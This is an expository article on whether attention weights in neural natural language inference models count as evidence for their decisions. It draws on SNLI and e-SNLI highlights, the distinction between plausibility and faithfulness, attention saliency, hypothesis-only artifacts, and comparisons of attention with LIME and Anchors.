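# Attention weights as evidence for neural explanations, and their limits

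## Attention weights, sentence pairs and two standards for an explanation

Attention is a component of neural networks that assigns a weight to each position of an input. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network uses them to compute a weighted average of its internal vectors. Because each weight lines up with a word, developers often print the weights as a heat map over the text and present the map as the evidence behind the network's answer. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether the weights provide such evidence, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys that debate. Much of the relevant work uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For this task, people have recorded which words they would point to as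 evidence.

The premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed" are labelled as a contradiction. A human annotator justified the label by writing, "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) use this pair as an illustration in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, and take *dog*, *sleeping* and *swims* from the justification as the important words. Annotators also mark important words directly, and these marked words are called highlights.

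Suppose a network also answers "contradiction", and its heat map is darkest over *swims* and *sleeping*. The map makes it look as if the network used the annotator's evidence, but that is true only if its answer depends on both words and on the conflict between them. In that case, the answer should change if the premise is replaced with one about a dog asleep indoors. A network that had only learned to associate *sleeping* with contradictions would also get the original pair right, and its map might look the same.

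### How soft attention computes a weight

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention for machine translation. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. The new model kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors before producing each word of the translation.

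First, a small trained network gives every position j a score eⱼ for how well it fits the word about to come. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into weights:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Finally, the weights set the shares in an average of the vectors hⱼ, which come from the encoder, the part of the model that turns words into vectors:

c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

The model passes c on to its later stages. This attention is "soft" because every position contributes to c, whereas hard attention selects some positions and drops the rest.

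If *swims*, *dog* and *camera* have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average would be (0.76, 0.33). Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore measures a position only relative to the others in the same input. It doesn't show that any of them mattered much to the answer, because the weights sum to 1 even when the input contains no useful words.

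Transformers, the family of networks behind current language models, score positions differently. In BERT, the transformer that Stacey and colleagues trained, the score is the dot product of a "query" vector and the position's "key" vector, divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax and the average stay the same. But each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, and the model has many layers, so a word has no single attention weight. Drawing a heat map therefore requires choosing a head and a layer, or a way of combining them.

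Researchers have read attention weights as evidence since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as grey-scale grids and used them to infer which source words had mattered more for each translated word. The grids were persuasive. In translating "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the model matched *zone* with *Area* and then worked backwards through the other two words. For the *l'* of *l'homme*, weight fell on both *the* and *man*, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

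The grids don't show that hⱼ stands for more than word j. The 2014 encoder reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the two results at every position, so each vector carries information about the whole input, with an emphasis on the words nearby. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a film review in which the vector at *movie* is only 80% *movie*, with the other 20% coming from *the* and *good*. A high weight at that position would then be partly a weight on *good*.

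Suppose the same split applies in the toy example, so that the vector at *swims* is 80% *swims* and 20% *dog*, while the other two vectors contain only their own words. The share of *swims* in the average drops from 0.67 to 0.53, and that of *dog* rises from 0.24 to 0.38, but the heat map still shows 0.67 and 0.24. Real encoders are non-linear and don't mix words in fixed proportions, so this calculation can't correct their heat maps. Those maps still attribute to each word whatever its position has picked up from neighbouring words.

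### SNLI and e-SNLI

The pair about the dog comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) present in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It holds 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote three more captions: one definitely true of the scene (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the hypotheses. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions included the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

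These labels are looser than those in formal logic, because the workers could draw on what they knew about the world and wrote each hypothesis about the same scene as its premise. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Likewise, the sentences about the swimming dog and the sleeping dog conflict only if they describe the same dog at the same moment. The label depends on this assumption, but no word in either sentence establishes it, so no highlight can mark it.

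For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Workers disagreed most about neutral pairs, for which kappa was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradictions. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Three years later, for *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked workers why each pair had its label. The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 justifications each. They saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label, so they were defending an answer that someone else had given. They first marked the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a sentence that included at least half of those words with the same spelling. The sentence also had to contain words they had not marked, on the reasoning that a proper justification must link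 the key words together. It had to make sense on its own, so Camburu and colleagues wanted sentences like "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women". Training pairs have one justification each, while validation and test pairs have three.

The rules differed by label, and so did the quality of what came back:

| Label | Marking rule | What the justification had to cover | Error rate |
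|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word of the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise | 19.55% |
| Neutral | Words of the hypothesis only | At least one relevant element | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | At least one word of each sentence | At least one relevant element | 9.38% |

The error rates come from a random sample of 1,000 justifications that Camburu and colleagues graded by hand, with partial credit for incomplete answers. The overall rate was 9.62%. Entailment had the highest rate, partly because its justifications had to cover the most, while workers had a reason to be brief and often gave one element where several were necessary. Many entailed hypotheses also repeat part of the premise almost word for word, which tempted annotators to just restate it. A filter for empty formulas, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]",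 caught 11% of the dataset, and annotators redid those. All of these figures describe the written justifications and don't measure the quality of the word highlights.

The ban on marking the premise of a neutral pair kept annotators from confusing the two sentences and made clear that the relation runs in one direction. But it also means that the marks leave out the premise for about a third of the dataset. If a model attends to the premise of a neutral pair, its attention will not match the marks, even if the annotator considered the premise too.

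### Marked words and written justifications

An extractive explanation, such as a highlight, consists of words chosen from the input, while a free-text justification can use any words. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) require highlights to be sufficient, meaning that the marked words together should reasonably indicate the label. They find that the highlights for e-SNLI's neutral pairs don't meet this standard. In one pair, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis is "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk". The highlight contains only the words "man running on the sidewalk", which don't indicate that the pair is neutral. The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running or a sidewalk, and a highlight can't mark information that is missing from the text.

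Even where highlights suffice, they don't show how the words relate to one another. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation consists of *person*, *woman*, *mountain* and *outdoors*. The model may have learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman. The list is the same either way, and it doesn't show that *woman* goes with *person* and *mountain* with *outdoors*. Sometimes the link is a fact found in neither sentence. In one e-SNLI example, a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around its yard in the hypothesis. The justification is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

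Two annotators can also mark the same words for different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts e-SNLI justifications into eight kinds of reasoning, gives an example in which both marked *sweatshirt* and *tank top*. One argued that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other argued that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Of 1,002 sentence pairs with three justifications each, 61.2% drew more than one kind of reasoning.

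The marks also vary. For *LiTEx*, two new annotators read 201 items with their existing justifications and marked the words that supported each justification. The annotators' overlap with each other, the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked, was 0.89. Their overlap with the original e-SNLI marks was only 0.66 and 0.71. If people who had read the justifications came no closer to the original marks, we shouldn't expect a network's heat map to match them perfectly, however good it is.

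Attention over input words is, at best, an extractive explanation that weights words by degree instead of simply selecting them. It can highlight *swims* and *sleeping*, but it has no way to express that a dog can't do both at once.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities one might want in an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system in which one component makes the prediction and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a text to explain it. Training pushes the text towards what people find convincing, but nothing in the set-up ties the text to the prediction. Some of the models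 trained on e-SNLI have a similar design.

The dog example shows how this could go wrong. In SNLI, hypotheses that contain *sleeping* are mostly contradictions, and Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a model given only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three balanced labels. A classifier might therefore answer "contradiction" because of *sleeping* alone, while a text generator adds "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." That sentence is true and gives a good reason for the label, but it is wrong as an account of the classifier, which did not use *swims*.

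An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a system that forecasts rain and gives the explanation that the god of thunder is angry. Few users would find this plausible, but if the system really based its predictions on this, the explanation would be faithful, and the system's designers would badly need to know about it.

How much the difference matters depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will learn to trust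 the answers that come with highlighted content words and will make better decisions, even though none of the highlighting shows what the model relied on.

Human highlights therefore can't test faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Marasović treat overlap with them as a measure of plausibility only. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests entirely, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. If a network wrongly labels the dog pair an entailment, a faithful explanation has to identify what caused the error, but no annotator marked that because they were all justifying the correct label.

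Attention had a reputation for being inherently interpretable, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as a claim that needs testing like any other. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it misleads. They would therefore rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than demand perfection. They also point out that heat maps assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they don't endorse. It is doubtful in NLI, where neither *swims* nor *sleeping* is a reason for "contradiction" on its own. A map that puts 0.4 on each would look the same whether the network had compared the two words or reacted to each separately.

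## What attention between premise and hypothesis records

A network that compares two sentences can use attention to link words across them. In the pair about the dog, the hypothesis word *sleeping* might put most of its weight on *swims* in the premise and very little on *camera*. The weights for all the hypothesis words form a grid whose pattern is an alignment between the words of the two sentences. An alignment can show which words the network brought together, but not how the comparison affected the label, because the network computes the label in later layers that the grid doesn't cover.

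Long before neural attention, MacCartney, Grenager and colleagues built a system that first aligned the two sentences and then judged entailment (*Learning to recognize features of valid textual entailments*, 2006). In one example, the premise is that Mitsubishi's vehicle sales in the US fell 46 percent, and the hypothesis is "Mitsubishi sales rose 46 percent". The system aligned *rose* with *fell* because its scoring rule gave antonyms the same top score as synonyms. A classifier then counted the aligned antonyms as evidence against entailment.

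Many earlier systems had no such second step and took a good alignment as a sign of entailment. MacCartney and colleagues show how this fails with a premise in which 25 of 67 dead were members of law enforcement agencies and the rest were civilians. The hypothesis is "25 of the dead were civilians". To register the conflict, a system could penalize aligning *civilians* with the law enforcement officers. But the search for the alignment with the lowest total penalty would then pair *civilians* with the same word at the end of the premise, and the system would probably output "entailed". The alignment has to contain the conflicting pair for the system to catch the conflict, so a good alignment is compatible with either answer.

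### Attention from the last word and from every word

In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) applied attention to SNLI. They used LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, updating an internal memory and producing an output vector at each word. Bowman and colleagues had encoded the premise and hypothesis separately with an LSTM and reached 77.6% accuracy, slightly less than the 78.2% of a classifier with hand-designed features.

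The starting point was a model without attention. One LSTM reads the premise, and a second LSTM starts from the first one's final memory and reads the hypothesis. The classifier receives only the last output vector, h_N. This is called conditional encoding because the second LSTM processes the hypothesis based on its memory of the premise. The model reached 80.9% accuracy, but everything it needs from the premise has to fit into the memory passed between the LSTMs.

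Attention relieves that bottleneck by keeping the output vector hᵢ for every premise word. Once the network has read both sentences, it scores each premise word against h_N, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and averages:

mᵢ = tanh(Wʸhᵢ + Wʰh_N)

αᵢ = softmax(w · mᵢ)

r = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The capital W's are trained matrices and w is a trained vector. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Accuracy rose to 82.3%.

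This version draws up one set of weights per sentence pair. The word-by-word version draws up a new set at every hypothesis word t, using that word's output vector and the previous average, and so produces a full grid:

mₜᵢ = tanh(Wʸhᵢ + Wʰhₜ + Wʳrₜ₋₁)

rₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢhᵢ + tanh(Wᵗrₜ₋₁)

The word-by-word model reached 83.5% accuracy on SNLI, the best result at the time. The three models had nearly the same number of trained parameters, about 250,000 excluding word vectors, so size doesn't explain the gains. Making the word-by-word model also attend from premise to hypothesis lowered its accuracy to 83.2%.

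Some of the heat maps looked like reasoning. When the hypothesis changed a coat from pink to blue, the model with a single set of weights attended to *pink* in the premise but not to *yellow*, which described a toy. The word-by-word weights matched *airplane* with *aircraft*, *trashcan* with *garbage can*, and *kids* with both *boy* and *girl*. They also linked *snow* to *outside* and *mother* to *adult*, and were low for an irrelevant clause about a rope. But Rocktäschel and colleagues picked these examples by hand from ten random validation pairs for each model, so the examples show that such alignments occur but not how often. In other examples, the single set of weights was spread more evenly over longer premises, and the word-by-word weights fell on function words when the two sentences were unrelated.

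Rocktäschel and colleagues themselves warned against reading too much into the maps. The reason is in the last step before the classifier, which in the simpler attention model is:

h* = tanh(Wᵖr + Wˣh_N)

The attended average r enters this sum, but so does h_N, which bypasses the attention weights. Training determines how much each contributes. Suppose r and h_N are single numbers, 0.8 and 0.9, and Wˣ is 1. If Wᵖ is also 1, replacing the attended content with its opposite, −0.8, lowers h* from about 0.94 to 0.10. If Wᵖ is 0.05, the same replacement lowers h* only from 0.74 to 0.70. The attention weights, and therefore the heat map, could be identical in both cases.

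Conditional encoding gives the classifier only h_N, the direct path, and still labels 80.9% of pairs correctly. That network was trained separately, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the attentive network relied on h_N to the same extent, but it does mean that a good label and a good heat map can occur more or less independently. For the unrelated sentences, Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected that the attentive network had relied mostly on h_N.

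The classifier receives only the final average, r_N, and the word-by-word grid does not show how much each weight affects it. The weights for the last hypothesis word enter r_N directly, while those for earlier words reach it through the term tanh(Wᵗrₜ₋₁), which the network applies again at every later word. A dark cell in the row for the second word could therefore mark a weight that affected r_N strongly or hardly at all.

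The warning appears again in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), Rocktäschel's doctoral thesis. The thesis also describes attention more carefully. The 2015 paper describes the model as "reasoning over entailments of pairs of words", while the thesis mostly describes it as comparing them, although the closing chapter still mentions "fine-grained reasoning patterns".

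### A model that has to go through the alignment

One way to address the warning is to remove the direct path. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) did this in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, though their aim was a smaller and faster model. They argued that NLI often needs little more than matching up small pieces of text. Suppose the premise says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside. Comparing *awake* with *cannot sleep* is enough to see that "Bob is awake" follows, and comparing *sunny* with *thunder and lightning* shows that "It is sunny outside" contradicts the premise.

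Their model works in three steps, which they call attend, compare and aggregate. Write aᵢ for the vector of a premise word and bⱼ for that of a hypothesis word. To attend, a small network F transforms each vector, and the dot product of two transformed vectors gives the alignment score:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

For each hypothesis word, a softmax over the premise words turns these scores into weights, and the weights yield an average cⱼ of the premise vectors. To compare, another network G takes the word together with its average and returns a comparison vector:

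vⱼ = G([bⱼ, cⱼ])

The model does the same for each premise word, using an average over the hypothesis. It then adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence and passes the two sums to a classifier. The basic version reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, and a version that also uses attention within each sentence reached 86.8%.

This design makes the alignment easier to interpret. In the basic version, aᵢ is the vector of a single word and contains no information from neighbouring words, so a weight on *swims* applies to that word alone. Before the final sums, premise and hypothesis words interact only through the alignment.

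Still, the weights can't rank the hypothesis words, because they sum to 1 for each word, whether it is *sleeping* or *a*. Each word contributes one comparison vector to the model's sum, and G, not the attention weights, determines how large that vector is and which label it favours. G also receives bⱼ itself alongside the average, and through this shorter direct path it can still learn to treat *sleeping* as a sign of contradiction whatever cⱼ contains.

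Some of the model's mistakes look like failures of comparison. For the premise "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open", it predicted "entailment", as did three other versions and models that Parikh and colleagues tested. They write that many of the shared errors had this form, in which the models missed one critical word. All four also predicted that "A band playing with fans watching" entails "A band watches the fans play". Nearly every word in that hypothesis closely matches a word in the premise, but matching single words doesn't capture the difference in who plays and who watches.

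### One premise, three labels

If alignment and decision are separate, the same alignment should turn up with different labels. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, showed a case of this. They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| A kid is taking a nap in the garden | Contradiction |
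| A kid is having fun in the garden with her family | Neutral |
| A kid is having fun in the garden | Entailment |

Their model was ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), on which many of the best NLI systems of the time were based. ESIM processes each sentence in both directions with LSTMs, aligns the resulting vectors by their dot products, and combines each vector with its aligned average, their difference and their element-wise product. More LSTMs process the combined vectors, and a classifier then predicts the label. ESIM labelled all three pairs correctly, but the three attention maps looked much alike.

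The maps are nearly the same because the hypotheses share most of their words, and the model computes the alignment scores from the word vectors before the later layers make any comparison. This isn't a fault in the model, since *kid* should align with *kid* whatever the label turns out to be. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the map as the evidence for "contradiction", because almost the same map would also be the evidence for "entailment".

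To find out what the decision drew on, Ghaeini and colleagues turned to gradients, which researchers had already used to score input words, and applied them to the alignment instead. Let S(y) be the model's score for the label y that it chose. The attention saliency of a word pair is

|∂S(y) / ∂eᵢⱼ|

This measure is the rate at which the label's score changes when that pair's alignment score changes slightly. It uses eᵢⱼ, the score before the softmax, so raising one score also takes weight away from the other words.

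A little calculus shows what this adds to the weights. Take a single average c = Σₖ αₖhₖ, and let g be the gradient of S with respect to c, that is, the direction in which a change to c would raise the label's score fastest. Then

∂S / ∂eⱼ = αⱼ g · (hⱼ − c)

The weight αⱼ is still there, but it is multiplied by how far the vector at position j departs from the average along the direction that matters to the label. (In ESIM each alignment score feeds two averages, one for the premise word and one for the hypothesis word, so there are two such terms to add.)

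In the toy example, *swims*, *dog* and *camera* had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These weights give the same attention map however the later layers use the average, but the saliencies change. If the label's score equals the first coordinate of the average, the saliencies are about 0.16, 0.18 and 0.02, so *dog* ranks just above *swims*. If it equals the second coordinate, they are about 0.22, 0.16 and 0.06, and *swims* ranks first. If the later layers ignore the average, all three are zero.

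The saliency maps did differ across the garden pairs. The contradiction label depended most on the alignments between *is playing* and *taking a nap* and on those for the garden phrase. The neutral label depended most on the alignment between *kid* and *with her family*, and the entailment label on the alignment between *is having fun* and *kid is playing*. Most of this fits how a person would explain the labels, particularly the neutral one, since only *with her family* distinguishes that hypothesis from the entailed one. The garden phrase is harder to explain, since both sentences place the child in the garden.

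Ghaeini and colleagues trained one ESIM with 50-dimensional vectors and another with 300-dimensional ones, and gave both the hypothesis "A man ordered a book". In one premise John ordered a book from Amazon, and in the other Mary did. ESIM-50 missed the gender of the names and answered "neutral" both times. ESIM-300 correctly answered "entailment" for John and "contradiction" for Mary. These answers show that the two models treated the names differently, yet their attention maps looked similar, even in the cells that link each name to *man*. The saliency maps differed, showing that ESIM-50 depended mainly on the alignment of *ordered*, and ESIM-300 more on the alignments of the names with *man*.

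This evidence comes from comparing pictures of a handful of sentence pairs by eye. Attention saliency also has two limits. Its absolute value hides whether a stronger alignment would raise or lower the label's score. And when one word takes nearly all the weight, the average c nearly equals that word's vector, so hⱼ − c and the saliency are both close to zero. The word can then look unimportant even though it supplies almost everything the later layers receive, because a small change in its attention score hardly changes c.

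### Which alignments a decision needs

A later and larger test came out in favour of the raw weights. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference*, studied Parikh's model, ESIM and BERT. They ranked the cells of the alignment grid by various importance scores, kept only the top-ranked cells, set the rest to zero and measured how far the model's label scores moved. They summed these distances over different cut-offs, so a lower total means a more faithful ranking. On SNLI, the totals were:

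| Ranking | Parikh's model | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Gradient scores | 1.42 | 2.84 | 1.77 |

The gradient scores, close relatives of attention saliency, did far worse than the weights. Part of this gap comes from the test itself. Setting a tiny weight to zero barely changes a weighted average, so deleting the smallest weights first is bound to disturb the model little. Jiang and colleagues also asked a different question from the one in the garden example. They asked which alignments are enough to preserve a prediction the model has already made. The same few alignments could be enough for "contradiction" in one pair and "entailment" in another, because the layers after the attention determine how the alignments affect the prediction.

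Jiang and colleagues also searched directly for the smallest set of alignments that keeps the label scores nearly unchanged. On SNLI, about 5 to 6% of the cells were enough. Selecting cells by attention weight instead required keeping 9% for ESIM, 28% for BERT and 42% for Parikh's model to do about as well. So ESIM's most heavily weighted cells come close to the smallest sufficient set, while the other two models' maps include many cells that could be removed with little effect on the label scores.

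They then looked at whether models reach correct answers through sensible alignments, using HANS, a test set in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. On the pairs labelled as entailments, Parikh's model was right 97% of the time, but two annotators judged only 42% of a sample of its alignments acceptable. For ESIM and BERT, they accepted over 90%. All three models did very badly on the pairs without entailment. Given "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", a model would align the identical words and answer "entailment".

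Jiang and colleagues changed the alignments without retraining the models. They used a separate program that identifies who does what to whom, and blocked every alignment except those between identical verbs and between phrases in the same role, so *president* had to line up with *doctor*. On the non-entailed pairs that only reuse the premise's words, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 99% for ESIM, from 3% to 88% for Parikh's model, and from 43% to 96% for BERT. Because changing the alignment changed the answers, this is much better evidence than any heat map that a decision depends on the alignment.

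The method did not help, however, with pairs in which the hypothesis is a complete clause taken from the premise, where all three models stayed at about 5% or less. MacCartney and colleagues had described a case like this in 2006. "Arafat targeted for assassination" aligns perfectly with "Sharon denies Arafat is targeted for assassination", but the word *denies*, which is outside the match, prevents the entailment.

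### When the hypothesis alone is enough

An alignment between premise and hypothesis is hardest to read as evidence when the decision didn't require the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without showing it the premises. Camburu and colleagues cite its 67% accuracy.

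The clues come from how workers wrote the hypotheses. *Sleeping* contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and *nobody* and *no* are quick ways to make a caption false. *Cat* is also a clue to contradiction, because many of the photos show dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as *animal* and *instrument*. For neutral pairs, they added a purpose or an adjective that the premise doesn't mention. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. No single clue word is very common, so a classifier has to learn many of them to reach 67%.

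Models with attention can also learn cues in the hypothesis that predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a version of Parikh's model without the premise, and it did about as well as their simple classifier. In the pair about the swimming dog, the full model may have learned to align activities with activities from other pairs that can't be solved without the premise, so it puts the weight of *sleeping* on *swims*. G then receives *sleeping* together with an average dominated by *swims*, and returns a vector that favours "contradiction" because of *sleeping* alone. The alignment is sensible and the label is correct, even though the premise played no part in the decision.

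How often this happens in a full model is harder to establish. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. Parikh's model scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues, and the drop supports that. But on the hard pairs the obvious clues point to the wrong label, so a model that gets about 70% of them right must be using the premise much of the time.

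Accuracy on the easy pairs doesn't show whether a model uses the premise, since it might use the premise even where it doesn't need to. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, therefore replaced every premise with "Something is happening". Almost any hypothesis is neutral with respect to that sentence, so a model that relied on it would match the original labels about a third of the time. RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT and trained for NLI, matched 51.4% of the labels on easy pairs and 28.1% on hard ones. It therefore gave the original label for a sizeable share of the easy pairs without the original premise.

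Newer models also do worse on the hard pairs. In the same study, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the easy pairs and 85.6% on the hard ones when given the real premises. That gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because hard pairs may be more ambiguous in other ways, and Ignatev and colleagues didn't run the replacement test on GPT-4o's text-only answers.

Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a BERT classifier trained only on the hypotheses from SNLI. It got 72% right on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 uses many of the same devices as the crowd workers, and more consistently.

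## Whether attended words match the words people mark as evidence

Many of the heat maps described so far come from a few sentence pairs that researchers inspected by eye. With the highlights in e-SNLI, researchers can check across thousands of pairs whether attention falls on the words that people mark as evidence. Such a match measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two in three language models on e-SNLI.

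### Turning weights into a set of words

Comparing attention with highlights requires a rule for converting the weights into a selection of words. The simplest rule is to select every word above a threshold. Precision is then the share of selected words that annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the rule selected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

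In the toy example, *swims*, *dog* and *camera* had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If annotators marked only *swims*, a threshold of 0.5 selects only that word and gives an F1 of 1. A threshold of 0.2 also selects *dog*, which halves the precision and lowers F1 to 0.67, although the weights haven't changed. For this reason *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that produce highlights, also includes the area under the precision-recall curve, which is calculated across thresholds instead of at a fixed one. Other researchers select as many words as the annotators marked, so that only the ranking matters.

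Even people score below 100% on this measure. In *LiTEx*, the overlaps between new annotators' marks and the original marks correspond to F1 scores of roughly 79% and 83%. Highlights may also leave out evidence that isn't needed to justify the label, so a method that selects this evidence loses precision.

### Attention, LIME and Anchors on one network

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, compared three ways of extracting important words from the same network. The network encodes the premise and hypothesis separately with an LSTM and scores pairs of positions by dot product, much as Parikh's model does. To get one score per word instead of a grid, they took the scores between the last position of one sentence and every word of the other. They passed these scores through tanh and selected the words that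 scored above a threshold. They did this before normalizing the scores to sum to 1, so the method can select several words in a sentence or none.

The other two methods, LIME and Anchors, use only the changes in the network's label when the input changes, not the network's internals. LIME deletes words from the sentence, records the network's new predictions, and fits a simple model that imitates the network for inputs close to the original. The words that count most in the simple model become the explanation. Anchors replaces words with others and looks for a set of words that keeps the label the same if left unchanged. If the network answers "contradiction" to nearly every hypothesis containing *sleeping*, that word is an anchor by itself. Thorne and colleagues ran both methods twice on each pair, once for each sentence.

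All three methods explain the same network, so differences in their scores come from the methods. The table gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets, all as percentages. The last row gives the scores for selecting every word, with F1 calculated from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report.

| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19.6 (20.0, 19.7) | 39.9 (46.7, 34.9) | 0.01 |
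| LIME | 53.7 (60.6, 48.3) | 61.6 (57.0, 66.9) | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.1 (42.1, 20.0) | 58.0 (53.1, 63.9) | 10 |
| Every word | 31.2 (18.5, 100) | 52.1 (35.2, 100) | – |

On the premise, attention was hardly better than chance, with a precision of 20.0% against 18.5% for selecting every word or picking words at random. On the hypothesis, it was clearly better than chance, with a precision of 46.7% against 35.2%, but it missed about two-thirds of the marked words. For both sentences, its F1 was lower than that of selecting every word.

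Annotators could not mark the premise of neutral pairs, so every premise word that a method selects there counts as an error. This probably explains some of the mismatch. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to focus on non-obvious elements rather than parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats, which are the easiest for an alignment to match. But LIME reached 53.7% when Thorne and colleagues scored it against the same marks. This suggests that the network's labels depended more on the premise words people would choose than its attention scores indicated.

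Anchors did poorly on the premise, perhaps for a different reason. If the hypothesis alone is enough to determine the network's label, almost any change to the premise leaves the label unchanged, so an anchor has few premise words to include. A short list of premise words might then accurately describe a network that barely used the premise.

The advantage of attention is speed, since the network computes the scores anyway. LIME has to run the network on many altered copies of each sentence. At the speeds in the table, explaining all 9,824 test pairs on a single processor thread would take about a week with LIME and less than two minutes with attention.

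### Pushing attention towards fewer words

Thorne and colleagues then tried to improve the match without training on the highlights. They added three penalties, or regularizers, to the training objective. If aᵢ are the normalized weights for one sentence, the penalties are:

R₁ = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

R₂ = (maxᵢ aᵢ − 1)²

R₃ = (minᵢ aᵢ)²

R₁ is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when one word has all the weight. R₂ is small only if at least one word has a weight near 1, and R₃ only if at least one has a weight near 0. The idea comes from multiple instance learning, in which a model is trained on labels for whole groups, here sentences, and must infer which members are responsible for the label.

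For the premise of a neutral pair, R₂ has a target of 0 instead of 1, in line with the ban, so the penalties partly reflect how the annotators worked. But R₁ and R₂ conflict in this case. Weights that sum to 1 can't all be 0, so the network can only get close to R₂'s target by spreading them evenly, which R₁ penalizes.

With R₁ alone, hypothesis F1 rose from 39.9% to 46.0%. R₂ and R₃ together raised it to 51.0%, and all three raised it to 57.8%, about the same as Anchors. Recall improved most, from 34.9% to 63.0%, while precision rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. These figures imply that the network went from selecting about three words for every four that people marked to nearly five. It matched people better partly by selecting more words, even though the penalties were supposed to make attention sparser. The final F1 is also less than six points above the score for selecting every word.

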